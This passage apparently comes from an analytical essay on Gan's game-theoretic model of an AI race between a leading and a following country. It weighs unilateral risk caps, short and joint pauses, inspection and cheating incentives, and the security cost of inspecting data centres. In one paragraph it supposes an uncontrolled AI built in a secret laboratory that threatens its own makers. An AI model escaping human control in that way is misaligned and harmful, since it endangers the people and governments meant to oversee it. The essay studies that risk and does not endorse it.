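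The objection is strongest against restraint by one country. In Gan's model, a cap on the monthly risk from the leader's own AI lowers the leader's risk of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when Gan leaves out the follower. When he includes a follower who is also racing, the same cap raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader when AI is most dangerous and lets the less careful follower catch up.

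A short pause by the leader does much better, because the leader can stop for up to 12 months without losing its place. Such a pause lowers the worldwide risk to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent for a 12-month pause by both countries. But these figures assume a six-month lead, and the best Chinese model was only about three months behind in December 2026. They also assume that the danger from both countries ends once either one completes its AI takeoff. If the follower's danger continues until it completes its own takeoff, even a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

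Supporters of an agreement reply that inspections don't have to catch every cheat. A country that would lose a valuable pause may be deterred by a one-in-three chance of being caught. This is a good answer to the claim that only perfect verification would work, but it may not satisfy a defence minister, because at a 32 percent chance of detection an attempt to cheat still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost about 5.2 in Gan's example, more than three times what either country would pay.

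Supporters can also point out that a country that cheats endangers itself, since an uncontrolled AI built in its secret laboratory would threaten it too. How much this deters a government depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is, but great danger can also weaken the threat of retaliation. When Gan uses the 80 percent risk from his own scenario, the honest country would at first rather let the cheating continue than restart the race. Its threat to restart the race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

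A cheat may also be unable to win the whole prize. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first after it resumes development. Cheating then helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a war.

Gan's calculation leaves out the risk that foreign inspectors who can verify a data centre may also learn how to sabotage it or steal from it. Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles, but they could count launchers without learning how to build a better warhead. An AI inspector may have to look at training records, which contain many of the secrets that competitors most want to protect.
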